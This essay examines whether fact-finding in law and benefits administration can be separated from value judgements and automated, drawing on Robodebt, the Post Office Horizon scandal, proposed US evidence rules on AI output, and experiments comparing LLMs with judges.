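Nobody disputed the facts in the US Supreme Court case *Urias-Orellana v. Bondi* (2026). Douglas Urias-Orellana fled El Salvador with his wife and child. He testified that a hitman had shot two of his half-brothers and vowed to kill the whole family, that men had threatened him after each of several moves, and that one had assaulted him. The immigration judge believed him but refused asylum because the threats didn't amount to "persecution". Under the precedents, death threats counted only if they were "so menacing as to cause significant actual suffering or harm", and he had supplied no medical or psychological evidence of that.

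Even with a perfect record of what happened to this family, the immigration judge would have had to decide how much a person must endure before the law offers protection, which is at least partly a value judgement. The Supreme Court nevertheless told appeal courts to review the whole conclusion as deferentially as a finding of fact, partly because refugee status depends mainly on factual findings about the applicant's experiences. An agency that automated everything courts review this deferentially would automate that value judgement too.

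### Choosing which facts to look for

An official could record thousands of true statements about Nora, from her rent to the colour of her front door, but the legal test determines which of them matter. Linna and Linna point out that new evidence can in turn change which rule applies. If a payslip shows that $50 of Nora's pay was a refund for travel, the official has to look up whether refunds count as income, and may then need to know more about the trips.

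Legislatures make many of the choices about which facts matter, and the designers of a program make others. A legislature that tells officials to ask who does the housework has adopted a view about what makes two people a couple. A program's form might have a box for shared bills but none for the reason people share them. It would record that Nora and Paul split the rent, but not that neither could afford to leave. Every entry would be true, but together they would wrongly suggest that Nora and Paul are a couple.

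Statisticians face the same problem when they choose a reference class, the group whose records they use to estimate a probability about one person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) describes the case of Charles Shonubi, who was caught at a New York airport in 1991 with 427.4 grams of heroin. He had made seven earlier trips, and his sentence depended on how much he had smuggled in total. The prosecution's expert used data on 117 other Nigerian smugglers arrested at the airport to calculate a 99% chance that Shonubi had carried at least 2,090.2 grams on the earlier trips.

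Shonubi was also a toll collector on the George Washington Bridge, and toll collectors presumably smuggle very little heroin. Statisticians have good reason not to use toll collectors as the reference class, because collecting tolls doesn't help predict how much a known smuggler carries. But predictive value can't settle some choices of reference class. Dahlman, a legal scholar whose work the encyclopedia discusses, would also ask whether a class puts its members at an unfair disadvantage, which is a value judgement even when the class predicts well.

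The group a program compares Nora with can change the result. Suppose a neighbour says she did cleaning jobs for cash, and a neighbour is twice as likely to say this if it's true as if it's false. If the program starts from a 30% chance, because 30% of casual workers hide some income, the neighbour's statement raises the odds that she did it from 3:7 to 6:7, or about 46%. If it starts from 60%, the rate in her suburb, the same statement raises the odds from 3:2 to 3:1, or 75%. The balance of probabilities requires more than 50%, so only the second calculation supports a finding against her.

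### How sure the decider has to be

A short calculation shows that a standard of proof also contains a value judgement. Let *p* be the probability that a disputed fact is true, given the evidence. Let C1 be the harm from wrongly finding the fact and C2 the harm from wrongly rejecting it.

If the decider finds the fact, the chance of being wrong is 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C1. If the decider rejects the fact, the chance of being wrong is *p*, so the expected cost is *p* × C2. Finding the fact is the better choice when

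(1 − *p*) × C1 < *p* × C2

Rearranging this gives *p* > C1/(C1 + C2). The threshold is therefore

p* = C1/(C1 + C2)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, each has a weight of 1 and the threshold is 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5, which corresponds to the balance of probabilities. If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the weights are 9 and 1 and the threshold is 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9. Writers often use a figure like this for proof beyond reasonable doubt, though courts generally don't give a number.

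Data can help measure the harm from wrong decisions, for instance by showing how many people lose their homes after an agency wrongly demands money, but it can't determine how many uncollected debts are as bad as one family losing its home.

The choice of threshold also affects how many mistakes a court makes. Suppose 100 defendants are each 80% likely to be guilty. With a threshold of 0.5, the court convicts them all and can expect 20 wrongful convictions. With a threshold of 0.9, it acquits them all and can expect 80 wrongful acquittals. A threshold of 0.5 always gives the fewest expected mistakes, so anyone who prefers 0.9 has decided that wrongful convictions are worse than wrongful acquittals. If one wrongful conviction is as bad as nine wrongful acquittals, 20 wrongful convictions are as bad as 180 wrongful acquittals, and the 0.9 threshold does less harm.

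The formula can also be used to work out from a threshold how the two errors are being weighed. If a benefits agency sends out debt notices whenever a program puts the chance of an overpayment at 0.2 or more, it is treating a missed overpayment as four times as bad as a wrongful demand, since 1/(1 + 4) is 0.2. Perhaps nobody at the agency intended this, and a programmer might have picked 0.2 because it produced a manageable number of letters.

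All of this assumes the probabilities are accurate. Linna and Linna warn that LLMs often express high confidence in wrong answers, so when an LLM says it is 90% sure, it may be right less than 90% of the time.

Someone must also decide how to combine probabilities. Suppose the agency has to prove both that Nora worked some extra shifts and that her employer paid her for them. Each fact is 70% likely, and neither affects the other. Each passes the 0.5 test on its own, so courts in the English tradition arguably treat the whole claim as proved. But the chance that both are true is 0.7 × 0.7, or only 49%.

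One proposed solution is to compare the agency's full story, which has a 49% chance of being true, with each rival story separately. The agency then wins easily, because there is a 21% chance that only the first fact is true, a 21% chance that only the second is true, and a 9% chance that neither is. Critics reply that Nora should win if any of the rival stories is true, and the chance of that is 51%. A program could apply either method, but a person has to choose between them first.

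### The gatecrasher paradox

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen described a case in 1977 that suggests a probability above the threshold may not be enough. At a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, 499 paid and 501 didn't. There were no tickets, and no witness can say who paid. The organisers sue one spectator. He is 50.1% likely to be someone who didn't pay, which is enough to meet the civil standard. Yet few people would hold him liable on that alone. The organisers could use the same argument to win against all 1,000 spectators, including the 499 who paid.

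Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem. In a related example, 99 of 100 prisoners in a yard attack a guard. Each prisoner is 99% likely to be guilty, but convicting one of them on that basis still seems wrong.

A benefits agency could face a similar situation if, out of every 1,000 casual workers whose records don't match, 501 had under-reported their pay. A program could accurately report that any one of these workers probably under-reported. Whether the agency may then demand money from that worker depends on why it is wrong to sue the spectator, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several competing explanations.

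Some writers think the problem is missing evidence, and that a court should be suspicious of a claimant who brings only a statistic when better evidence should exist. On this view, a system that outputs probabilities should also list what is missing from the file, and the agency should get Nora's payslips before deciding anything. This is sensible advice, but missing evidence doesn't fully explain the paradox, because nobody at the rodeo could have produced better evidence.

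Others object that the probability is too fragile. One honest witness who saw the spectator pay would overturn it, and verdicts should be more stable than that. Developers could test for this by calculating how much a system's answer would change if a plausible new document turned up. But new evidence might turn up in almost any case.

A third explanation is that the statistic has no connection with what this spectator did. The organisers could use it against him whether he paid or climbed the fence. Some writers infer that it has no value as evidence. Dahlman disagrees, but argues that verdicts based on such statistics give people no extra reason to behave lawfully, since someone who pays is as likely to lose as someone who doesn't. An agency that accepted this explanation would separate evidence of Nora's own conduct from statistics about people like her. It could use a risk score to decide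 whose payslips to request, but not to decide what she earned. This is probably the most useful explanation for agencies, because the rule it implies is clear and payslips usually exist.

Other writers deny that legal proof is a matter of probability. Cohen, in an extract on the Harvard Wiki, treats the parties as competing to present the stronger case rather than sharing a fixed amount of probability. Clermont, a legal scholar, argues that courts deal in beliefs, not probabilities. Some say that a verdict requires knowledge, which a statistic like the odds against a lottery ticket can't provide. If any of them is right, even a very high probability from an AI system can't by itself justify a finding. The system would also have to produce evidence that supports a particular account of what the person did.

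Finally, a few writers think courts should accept the statistic. They argue that courts already rely on eyewitnesses, who are often wrong, so refusing good statistics may lead to more mistakes. A machine's probability would then be enough, provided it was accurate. Hunt and Mostyn (2019) take the more moderate view that English judges are right to reason with probabilities because it helps them avoid contradicting themselves. They don't claim that such reasoning is sufficient or even necessary for good fact-finding.

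Schauer (2021), in *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification*, objects to the rodeo example because courts normally start with a specific allegation, rather than starting with a person and then trying to work out whether that person did something wrong. The example is therefore a poor guide to ordinary trials, but it may be a better guide to a program that scores every claimant in the country and then looks for overpayments among those with high scores.

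People can agree on every number and still disagree about whether having the fewest mistakes overall justifies making honest spectators pay twice.

### Making the value judgements in advance

Defenders of a division of labour can accept most of this but point out that values don't affect the answers to many factual questions. Whether a payslip shows $300 or $400 doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the welfare system. People often disagree about facts simply because the evidence is poor. The judges in the land dispute disagreed about whom to believe, but their views on how a country should distribute land wouldn't have helped them decide.

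Defenders can also say that people could make the value judgements first. For example, setting a road's speed limit and the margin of error to allow are political decisions, but once people have made them, a speed camera can measure a car's speed without making any value judgement. Similarly, a legislature can list the facts that matter and set the standard of proof, and an agency can decide which reference classes are fair, before a machine processes any files.

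This is a good reply, but it depends on somebody noticing there is a choice to make. The programmer who picked 0.2 made a value judgement for the whole agency without knowing it. An agency could prevent this by publishing each threshold with the cost ratio it implies, so that people could argue about the ratio. The agency would also need to let officials add facts that the designers didn't foresee, such as the reason two former partners still share a house.

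The reply works less well for characterisation. A legislature can set a standard of proof and leave it unchanged for decades, but it can't say in advance exactly what is "reasonable" or "cruel" without turning those standards into rules. Courts can narrow a standard by stating general principles, as Steinman recommends, but the principles won't settle every case, and someone has to weigh the particular facts of the rest.

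### Which steps separate in Nora's case

| Step | Can a machine do it without making value judgements? | What people have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what evidence to collect | Partly | Which facts about a household matter, and whether the list leaves any out |
| Finding her fortnightly earnings | Yes | The standard of proof, in advance |
| Finding who paid the rent and where she spent Christmas | Yes, once someone has chosen the questions | The questions and the standard of proof |
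| Deciding whether she and Paul were a couple | No | How much each circumstance counts |
| Calculating the debt | Yes | The payment rates, in advance |
| Deciding whether she knowingly misreported | Mostly | Whether she had a good justification |
| Deciding whether to waive the debt | No | How much hardship is enough, and how much of the debt to forgive |

The question of what Nora earned is the easiest to separate from evaluative ones, though the result still depends on a legal choice about how to treat uncertainty. Suppose the payslips were lost, and the other evidence made it 60% likely that she earned $400 rather than $300 in all ten of the disputed fortnights. Courts usually treat a fact as certain once someone has proved it, so Nora would owe the full $500. A program could just as easily charge her 60% of that, or $300. Some people would find that fairer, and others would call it absurd,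 since she owes either $500 or nothing. Neither an official nor a machine applying existing law has to settle that disagreement.

What Nora knew when she reported her earnings is a question of fact, though it is hard to answer because it concerns her state of mind. Officials should reach the same answer whether or not they feel sorry for her.

Whether Nora and Paul were a couple is different, because two officials could agree about the car loan, the rent, Christmas and everything else in the file and still disagree on the answer if one gives more weight to shared money and the other to commitment. A machine that reads payslips accurately enough could therefore settle the $500 that depends on Nora's earnings, but a person would still have to decide about the other $1,600 and the waiver.

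## How reliable algorithmic fact-finding is

A machine can determine what Nora earned only if it reads her payslips correctly and the payslips are accurate. In Australia, a benefits agency drew false conclusions from accurate tax records. In Britain, prosecutors relied on accounting records that were wrong. Both cases involved conventional software and predate LLMs that can read a case file, but an LLM could make either mistake.

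### Robodebt: false debts from true figures

From 2015 to 2019, under a scheme known as Robodebt, Australia's benefits agency compared tax records with the earnings claimants had reported. The tax office often had only one total for each job, sometimes covering a whole year, while benefit payments depended on earnings in each fortnight. When claimants didn't supply payslips or bank statements, the scheme spread the total evenly over the fortnights and charged them for any apparent overpayment.

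Suppose a shop assistant earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights. He then loses his job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefit, correctly reporting that he earned nothing. Under the simplified payment rule from Nora's case, the program would reason as follows:

1. He earned 13 × $1,000 = $13,000 in the year.
2. Spread over 26 fortnights, that is $500 a fortnight.
3. Each benefit payment should have been ($500 − $150) × 0.5 = $175 lower.
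4. Over 13 fortnights on benefit, he owes 13 × $175 = $2,275.

He actually owes nothing. The tax record and the division were both accurate, but he never earned $500 in any fortnight. If Nora was single, she owes $500, but the same method would calculate her debt as about $4,300.

Averaging is sometimes accurate, which makes its fault easy to miss. If someone is on benefit all year and always earns more than $150 a fortnight, but never enough to lose the whole payment, averaging gives the right total because each extra dollar reduces her payment by 50 cents, whichever fortnight she earns it in. False debts arise mainly when the program moves wages from fortnights in which a person claimed nothing into fortnights on benefit. An agency that tested the method on people with steady part-time jobs would have found it accurate before using it on people who moved in and out of work.

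The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme called the scheme a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in its *Report* (2023). Officials had sometimes used income averages before, but Robodebt removed much of the human checking and left claimants to disprove the debts, in some cases with payslips from years earlier. If a person did not reply, the agency in effect treated that as evidence of what they had earned. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful claims at about A$1.76 billion, against some 433,000 people.

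This error continued after someone found it, although supporters of automation argue that people can find an error in a shared system and correct it once. In 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that averaged income couldn't prove a debt. The agency didn't appeal, so no court had to decide the point, and the agency kept using averages against other people. The government conceded only in November 2019, in a Federal Court case, that a debt calculated this way had no proper legal basis.

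A simple instruction not to raise a debt without fortnightly income figures would have prevented Robodebt. Reading documents more accurately would not have, since the agency often had no payslips to read.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

In 1999, the British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in branches run by self-employed subpostmasters. If Horizon recorded more cash than a branch held, the Post Office normally demanded the difference from the subpostmaster. Over about 16 years, courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, false accounting and similar offences in cases that relied on Horizon. The Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of them.

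Horizon sometimes created the shortfalls. In one fault, named after the Scottish branch of Dalmellington, the screen froze while a subpostmaster was recording an £8,000 cash transfer. She pressed Enter several more times. Horizon recorded the transfer four times, a total of £32,000, and the accounts then appeared to be £24,000 short. An auditor or an LLM could have read every figure in those accounts correctly and still concluded that the money was missing.

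English law made computer records hard to challenge in criminal trials after 2000. Until then, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on such a record to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that section after the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, criticised it. Courts then presumed that a computer was working unless there was evidence that it wasn't, as they already did for mechanical devices.

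In theory, a subpostmaster could rebut the presumption. But the best evidence of faults was in records held by Fujitsu and the Post Office, and a defendant who didn't know about a fault couldn't easily ask for the right document. Many people pleaded guilty to lesser charges to avoid prison.

The presumption also encourages a mistake about probability. In an invented example, 10,000 branches submit accounts every month, and a fault creates a false shortfall in one account in 10,000. The system is right 99.99% of the time, but it still produces 12 false shortfalls a year. If dishonest subpostmasters cause another 12, half of the people whose accounts are short are innocent. A system's overall reliability is therefore little help in explaining why one account is short. A court also needs to know how often such shortfalls come from faults.

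In *Bates v Post Office Ltd (No 6: Horizon Issues)* (2019), the High Court found that faults in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, could and did cause shortfalls in branch accounts, and that its first version wasn't "remotely robust". The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by legislation in 2024.

Reform of the presumption has been slower. From January to April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on how to change it, but left it in force in the meantime. One difficulty is deciding which computer evidence a change should cover, because few people want an expert to vouch for the software behind every text message or breath test. Bringing back section 69 might not help much. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's tills were working. A Post Office employee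 who had never heard of the Dalmellington fault could have sincerely said that Horizon was working.

### The proposed American rule on AI evidence

American rulemakers have considered a stricter test for some kinds of machine evidence. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 already governs expert opinions. It requires the side calling an expert to show that, more likely than not, the opinion will help the judge or jury, is based on enough facts, comes from reliable methods, and applies those methods reliably to the case.

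Rule 702 covers an AI tool when an expert uses it. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), by Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts changes to the federal evidence rules, describes the gap that remains. Suppose a prosecutor wants to prove that the man in a shop's security footage is the defendant. If a specialist compares the two faces, the judge has to examine her methods. If a technician runs the image through a facial recognition program and prints out a match, Rule 702 doesn't clearly apply, even though the technician may have no idea how the program works.

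Proposed Rule 707 would close that gap. It would apply Rule 702's four requirements to machine output that no expert presents, if the same output would count as expert opinion coming from a person. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules published a draft for comment in August 2025. It then held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026).

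Two cases in the committee's papers show how Rule 702 already applies when an expert relies on software. In *Jackson v. Nuvasive*, a damages expert used a commercial tool that scored the importance of patents, but he couldn't explain how it calculated the scores. The court excluded his testimony. In *Matter of Weber*, an expert in a New York trust dispute checked his figures with Microsoft Copilot and couldn't remember what he had typed. The court repeatedly entered the same question into Copilot and got a different answer each time. The committee's reporter, who drafts its proposals, argues that a party should have to give the same proof of reliability when it offers such output without an expert.

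### Objections to the rule

Critics of the draft rule disagreed about whether it addressed a real problem. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the Justice Department considered the need speculative and thought Rule 702 was enough. A witness in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026) had found no case in which a party offered a generative AI system's conclusions without an expert. But the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties already present AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

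These positions can be reconciled because facial recognition isn't usually generative AI. A search for chatbot conclusions could therefore find nothing while defendants faced other kinds of machine evidence.

Other critics feared that the rule's wording would let in more unreliable testimony, as the Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, argues in *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026). Because the rule explains how to offer machine output without an expert, it could be read as permission to do so, and software is often cheaper than a specialist. Some commenters therefore wanted to require an expert every time. Others replied that independent tests could show a system's reliability without an expert.

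One witness also objected to borrowing the wording of Rule 702, which was written for people, and thought judges would struggle to translate it "into the world of machines, models and algorithms". The reporter replied that courts are already managing to do so, and that separate tests would subject the same software to one standard when used with an expert and another when used without one.

Systems that nobody can fully explain, including every LLM, are harder to deal with. In an article excerpted in the committee's papers, Feigenson and Carney say that an adequate explanation must match what the system did, make sense to the person hearing it, and be detailed enough to justify the result. They doubt that any expert could meet that standard exactly for generative AI. The committee's draft note says that judges should usually exclude the output of an unexplainable process, but that a party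 can overcome this by showing, for instance through validation studies, that the process has a low error rate.

Testing is probably a better safeguard than explanation. A fluent explanation can be wrong, and Robodebt's method was easy to explain. But the test has to involve people like the one in the case. Under the draft note, judges should ask whether a system's training data represents the relevant population and whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances. An error rate measured on workers with steady wages would not meet that standard if the agency used it against the shop assistant.

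### What happened to the rule in 2026

On 7 May 2026, the committee rewrote the draft but decided not to publish the new version because it wanted technology specialists to examine it first. Overley (2026), in *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results*, called this a dramatic delay. The new version would ordinarily require an expert and allow other proof only "in exceptional circumstances". It would also require parties to give notice before using AI evidence, and it replaced "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence" because most commenters found the older term too broad.

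Furman reported the decision to the Standing Committee, the parent body, for its meeting on 3 and 4 June, listing Rule 707 as an item for information, not for a vote. The revised text would need another round of public comment. Bloomberg Law calculated in May, in *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), that no version could take effect for more than three years.

The committee arranged a symposium for October. According to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, the participants would consider whether the rule was necessary and, if so, how to make it workable. The discussion seems to have made adoption less likely. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project, amid worries about the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and how to define AI.

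Even if the rule survives, it would leave large gaps. It probably wouldn't have covered Horizon, since a ledger of branch transactions isn't much like an expert's opinion, and the new definition of AI requires a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions. It also wouldn't have covered a benefits agency's internal decisions, because agencies generally don't have to follow the courts' rules of evidence. And the rule governs only what the parties offer as evidence, so it wouldn't apply to a judge who privately asked an LLM which witness to believe.

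### Forged records

The same committee has drafted a rule on deepfakes, which are convincing fakes made with AI. At present, a party who offers a video needs only enough evidence for a reasonable person to find it genuine. Under draft Rule 901(c), if the opponent produced enough evidence that AI had fabricated the video, the party offering it would have to persuade the judge that it was more likely than not authentic. Simply calling the video a deepfake wouldn't be enough, since otherwise anyone could put the other side to the expense of authenticating every recording.

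The committee has held this draft back too. In a survey of federal trial judges, only 15 of 931 respondents had dealt with a deepfake challenge. That figure counts challenges, so it leaves out any fakes that nobody noticed. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake Evidence* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Meta had both warned that deepfakes could cause difficulty for American courts.

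For an agency that wants a machine to read payslips, forged documents may matter more than forged videos, because anyone with an image generator can fake a payslip. A system can accurately extract "$300" from a forged payslip. An official can check the figure with the employer or the bank, and a program could too if it had access to their records.

### Reading a case file

LLMs are good at reading documents. The *Vals Legal AI Report* (February 2025), by the testing company Vals AI, compared commercial legal AI tools with human lawyers on the same tasks, grading both against reference answers. In answering questions about documents, the best tool scored 94.8% and the lawyers scored 70.1%. In building a chronology, the best tool and the lawyers tied at 80.2%. The lawyers did better at marking up changes to contracts.

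Those tools are now almost two years old, and current models are considerably stronger. But lawyers who miss a fifth of what belongs in a chronology aren't a very demanding standard, so a claim that an AI system matches them shouldn't reassure Nora much.

Britain's Home Office tested an LLM on real asylum cases, using it to summarise interviews so that officials could find the important parts of a long transcript more quickly. In *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), the Home Office estimated that the tool saved about 23 minutes a case. It also found that 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript, and removed those summaries from the pilot.

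The 9% figure combines missing references and false statements, though a false statement is the more serious fault. Officials could catch both by reading the whole transcript, but then they wouldn't save the 23 minutes.

Small error rates also add up within one file. Suppose a system reads each payslip correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent. Nora has 26 payslips for the year, so the chance that the system misreads at least one is 1 − 0.99^26, or about 23%.

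A program can catch most of those errors by checking that the payslips add up to the tax office's total, which in Nora's case is $19,000. If the system misread one $300 payslip as $800, the sum would be $19,500 and an official could look for the mistake. The yearly total is a very good check on figures from other sources, but it can't prove what she earned in a given fortnight. The agency behind Robodebt used such totals to make up fortnightly figures rather than to check existing ones.

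No such check exists for whether Nora and Paul had separated. Nothing in the file has to add up to a known total, so a system could leave out the landlord's sentence about the spare room without causing a discrepancy.

### Weighing evidence that conflicts

When documents disagree, a fact-finder has to decide which ones to believe. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), Wan, Wallace and Klein tested how LLMs do this. They gave models web pages arguing each side of disputed questions and examined which features of a page made a model adopt its answer.

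The models relied heavily on how relevant a page was to the question and largely ignored features that people tend to treat as signs of reliability, such as scientific references or a neutral tone. If an LLM treated Nora's file this way, a neighbour's letter headed "Why Nora and Paul are still a couple" could outweigh a counsellor's brief note that mentioned the separation in passing, which is the opposite of what Australian guidance tells officials to do.

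The study is limited as evidence about courts because it used web pages instead of case files and its models are several generations old. A court could also instruct a model to consider each author's independence and opportunity to observe, which might remove much of the problem. The court would have to test this, for example by swapping the letters' authors while leaving the wording alone. If the model weighs sources properly, its answer should change when the counsellor's words are attributed to Nora's sister.

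### Judging who is telling the truth

A common argument for human fact-finders is that they can see the witness. Bond and DePaulo's *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006) combined the results of experiments involving more than 24,000 people to measure how well people detect lies. On average, people judged 54% of statements correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They recognised 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies, because they tended to believe what they heard.

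AI systems can lean much further towards disbelief. Markowitz and Levine, in *The (In)efficacy of AI Personas in Deception Detection Experiments* (2025), had AI judges assess recordings of people who were lying or telling the truth. In an interrogation setting, the AI judges recognised 85.8% of the lies but only 19.5% of the truths. When people were describing their friends, the AI judges mostly believed them.

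A company could use the first of those figures to advertise a lie detector that catches 86% of liars, but the detector's usefulness depends just as much on the second figure. Suppose 1,000 benefit claimants give interviews and 200 of them are lying.

| | Liars called liars | Honest people called liars | Share of accusations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI judges, at the interrogation rates | 172 of 200 | 644 of 800 | 21% |
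| People, at the average rates | 94 of 200 | 312 of 800 | 23% |

The agency knew before any interview that 20% of the people were lying. Someone accused by a human or AI judge is only slightly more likely than that to be lying, and the AI judges would also accuse twice as many honest people as the human judges would.

Newer systems may do better, and AI judges that catch more lies without accusing more honest people would be worth having. But researchers can measure this only when they know who lied. In experiments, they usually know because they asked some people to lie, and a volunteer lying about a small matter may behave very differently from a frightened claimant telling the truth. Volokh proposes a more realistic test, using testimony from real cases in which conclusive evidence emerged later. This would still leave out every case in which no such evidence emerged, where the decider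 has to depend on the witness.

Comparing a witness's testimony with the other evidence is the more promising method for both people and machines. An LLM can check 300 pages of testimony against bank records and point out that a man's card was used to buy petrol 200 kilometres away when he says he was at home. It can't tell from those records whether he lied, forgot the date or lent someone his card.

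### What a live hearing adds

At a hearing, the judge can question a witness directly. His answer may lead both sides to seek more evidence, such as a toll receipt or his brother's testimony. A court can order people to attend and hand over documents, and witnesses who lie under oath risk prosecution. The other side can also question witnesses, and often knows far better than the judge what to ask.

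Much of this could have helped in the two scandals. The shop assistant needed someone to ask him the date he lost his job. The subpostmasters needed access to the records of Horizon's faults, and a long fight over disclosure greatly helped them eventually win in the High Court.

Yet many subpostmasters did have live hearings. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, told a jury in 2010 that she hadn't stolen the £74,000 missing from her accounts, and an expert witness for the defence raised possible faults in Horizon. The jury convicted her, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. The people who watched her testify couldn't tell that she was innocent. A hearing that only lets the decider watch the witness is therefore a poor safeguard, and it works much better if it forces the other side to disclose what it knows.

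Live testimony can also change the result of a case without anyone finding out whether the new result is more accurate. In the Trinidadian land dispute, a system that had only the case file would probably have relied on the old letters, as the Court of Appeal did, instead of believing the two witnesses.

An LLM could gather some of the information that a hearing supplies. It could telephone Nora, ask what she meant by "together for Christmas", request the missing payslips and put the neighbour's claim to her. Because it would then be working from more than the original file, a fair test of its accuracy would have to include its choice of questions. A test on finished case files can't measure that choice, because a person has already decided what to put in them.

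## How well language models apply legal rules

Recent LLMs apply the law to established facts very reliably when the rule is clear and someone supplies the right legal materials. But researchers have found that, on questions that divide judges, a model may change its answer when they reword the question or even repeat it word for word.

Some of the best evidence comes from two experiments that Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran repeated on LLMs. Other researchers had already run both experiments on American federal judges, so we can compare the LLMs' results with the judges'.

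### A war-crimes appeal

In an experiment published in 2016, Spamann and Klöhn gave 31 judges an appeal closely based on the case of Momčilo Perišić. An international tribunal had convicted Perišić, formerly the Yugoslav army's most senior officer, of aiding war crimes by supporting Bosnian Serb forces. The legal question was whether someone who helps an army can be guilty of aiding its crimes if he didn't specifically direct his help towards those crimes.

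The researchers varied the precedent and the defendant's conduct after the war. Some judges received an earlier decision that supported the conviction, and the rest received one that counted against it. Some read about a defendant who regretted the violence and later joined a reconciliation commission, and the rest read about one who publicly ridiculed the tribunal. Judges have good legal reason to follow precedent, even though these precedents weren't strictly binding, but a defendant's conduct after the war should have little or no bearing on his guilt. Spamann and Klöhn later gave the same case to 91 law students.

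In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave the case to OpenAI's GPT-4o, running each of its four versions 25 times. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction, calculated from the differences between groups that Posner and Saran report.

| Defendant | Precedent | GPT-4o | Judges | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | Supports conviction | 100% | 40% | 91% |
| Unsympathetic | Supports conviction | 96% | 100% | 92% |
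| Sympathetic | Against conviction | 80% | 83% | 60% |
| Unsympathetic | Against conviction | 72% | 88% | 61% |

The widest gap is in the first row, where precedent supported convicting the remorseful defendant. GPT-4o always upheld his conviction, but most of the judges didn't. Posner and Saran conclude that GPT-4o is a formalist, much like the students.

That description fits the top half of the table better than the bottom half. GPT-4o upheld 38 of the 50 convictions (76%) that precedent counted against, while the students upheld about 60%. Posner and Saran suspect that the model leans towards affirming, perhaps because appeal courts usually do. The judges' results are also odd, since the judges were twice as likely to uphold the sympathetic defendant's conviction when precedent was against it. There were only about eight judges for each version, so chance may explain some of this.

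Posner and Saran then reran the case 14 times, mostly on newer models, and 12 of the reruns had results closer to the students' than to the judges'. Google's Gemini 3 Pro followed precedent and ignored sympathy. Some other models responded to sympathy, and one run of Gemini 2.5 Pro was harsher on the remorseful defendant. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o missed the sympathetic details because the trial judgment was too long for it and it had to work from summaries. That is doubtful because, by their own account, those details were in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

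They also tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge. When they told it that real judges respond to sympathy and that it should too, it mentioned the defendant's remorse but set it aside. When they told it to decide as a legal realist (someone who thinks judges do and should look beyond the stated law), it upheld the conviction every time and defended the result with policy arguments. A court could not have made this model decide like its judges through prompting alone.

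### A car accident and two possible laws

Klerman and Spamann's experiment, published in 2024, used a more ordinary case. A woman is badly injured in a car her friend is driving. A court has valued her pain, disfigurement and similar losses at $750,000. Kansas law limits such damages to $250,000, while Nebraska law has no limit. The judge must decide which state's law applies.

The researchers varied three features, each with two settings. This is called a 2×2×2 design and gives eight versions of the case:

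- *The court.* Wyoming has a rule, which is to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota has a standard, under which the judge works out which state has the "most significant relationship" to the dispute and uses that state's law. The researchers took this to be the state where both people lived at the time.
- *The accident.* It happened in Kansas to two people from Nebraska, or in Nebraska to two people from Kansas.
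- *Sympathy.* Details such as whether someone was a paramedic or a drug dealer made either the injured woman or the driver more sympathetic.

The researchers gave the case to 61 federal judges. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 the same materials 200 times, 25 for each version. In all 200 runs, GPT-5 chose the law that the researchers counted as correct, while the judges chose it in 52% of cases. Sympathy had no significant effect on the choices of either.

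| Court | Accident | Expected answer | Judges who gave it | GPT-5 runs that gave it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (rule) | Nebraska | Nebraska law, no cap | 7 of 8 | 50 of 50 |
| Wyoming (rule) | Kansas | Kansas law, cap | 3 of 5 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota (standard) | Nebraska | Kansas law, cap | 6 of 23 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota (standard) | Kansas | Nebraska law, no cap | 16 of 25 | 50 of 50 |

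The gap between 100% and 52% probably overstates GPT-5's advantage. Most of the judges, 48 in all, had the South Dakota version, and only 22 of them (46%) gave the expected answer. Of the 13 judges who had Wyoming's rule, ten (77%) did.

South Dakota's standard may allow either answer. Courts must consider where the injury and the careless act happened, where the people lived and where their relationship was centred. According to an official comment, a shared home state is only "likely" to have the most significant relationship. One judge chose Kansas law because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment were all in Kansas. Posner and Saran doubt that such a ruling is wrong.

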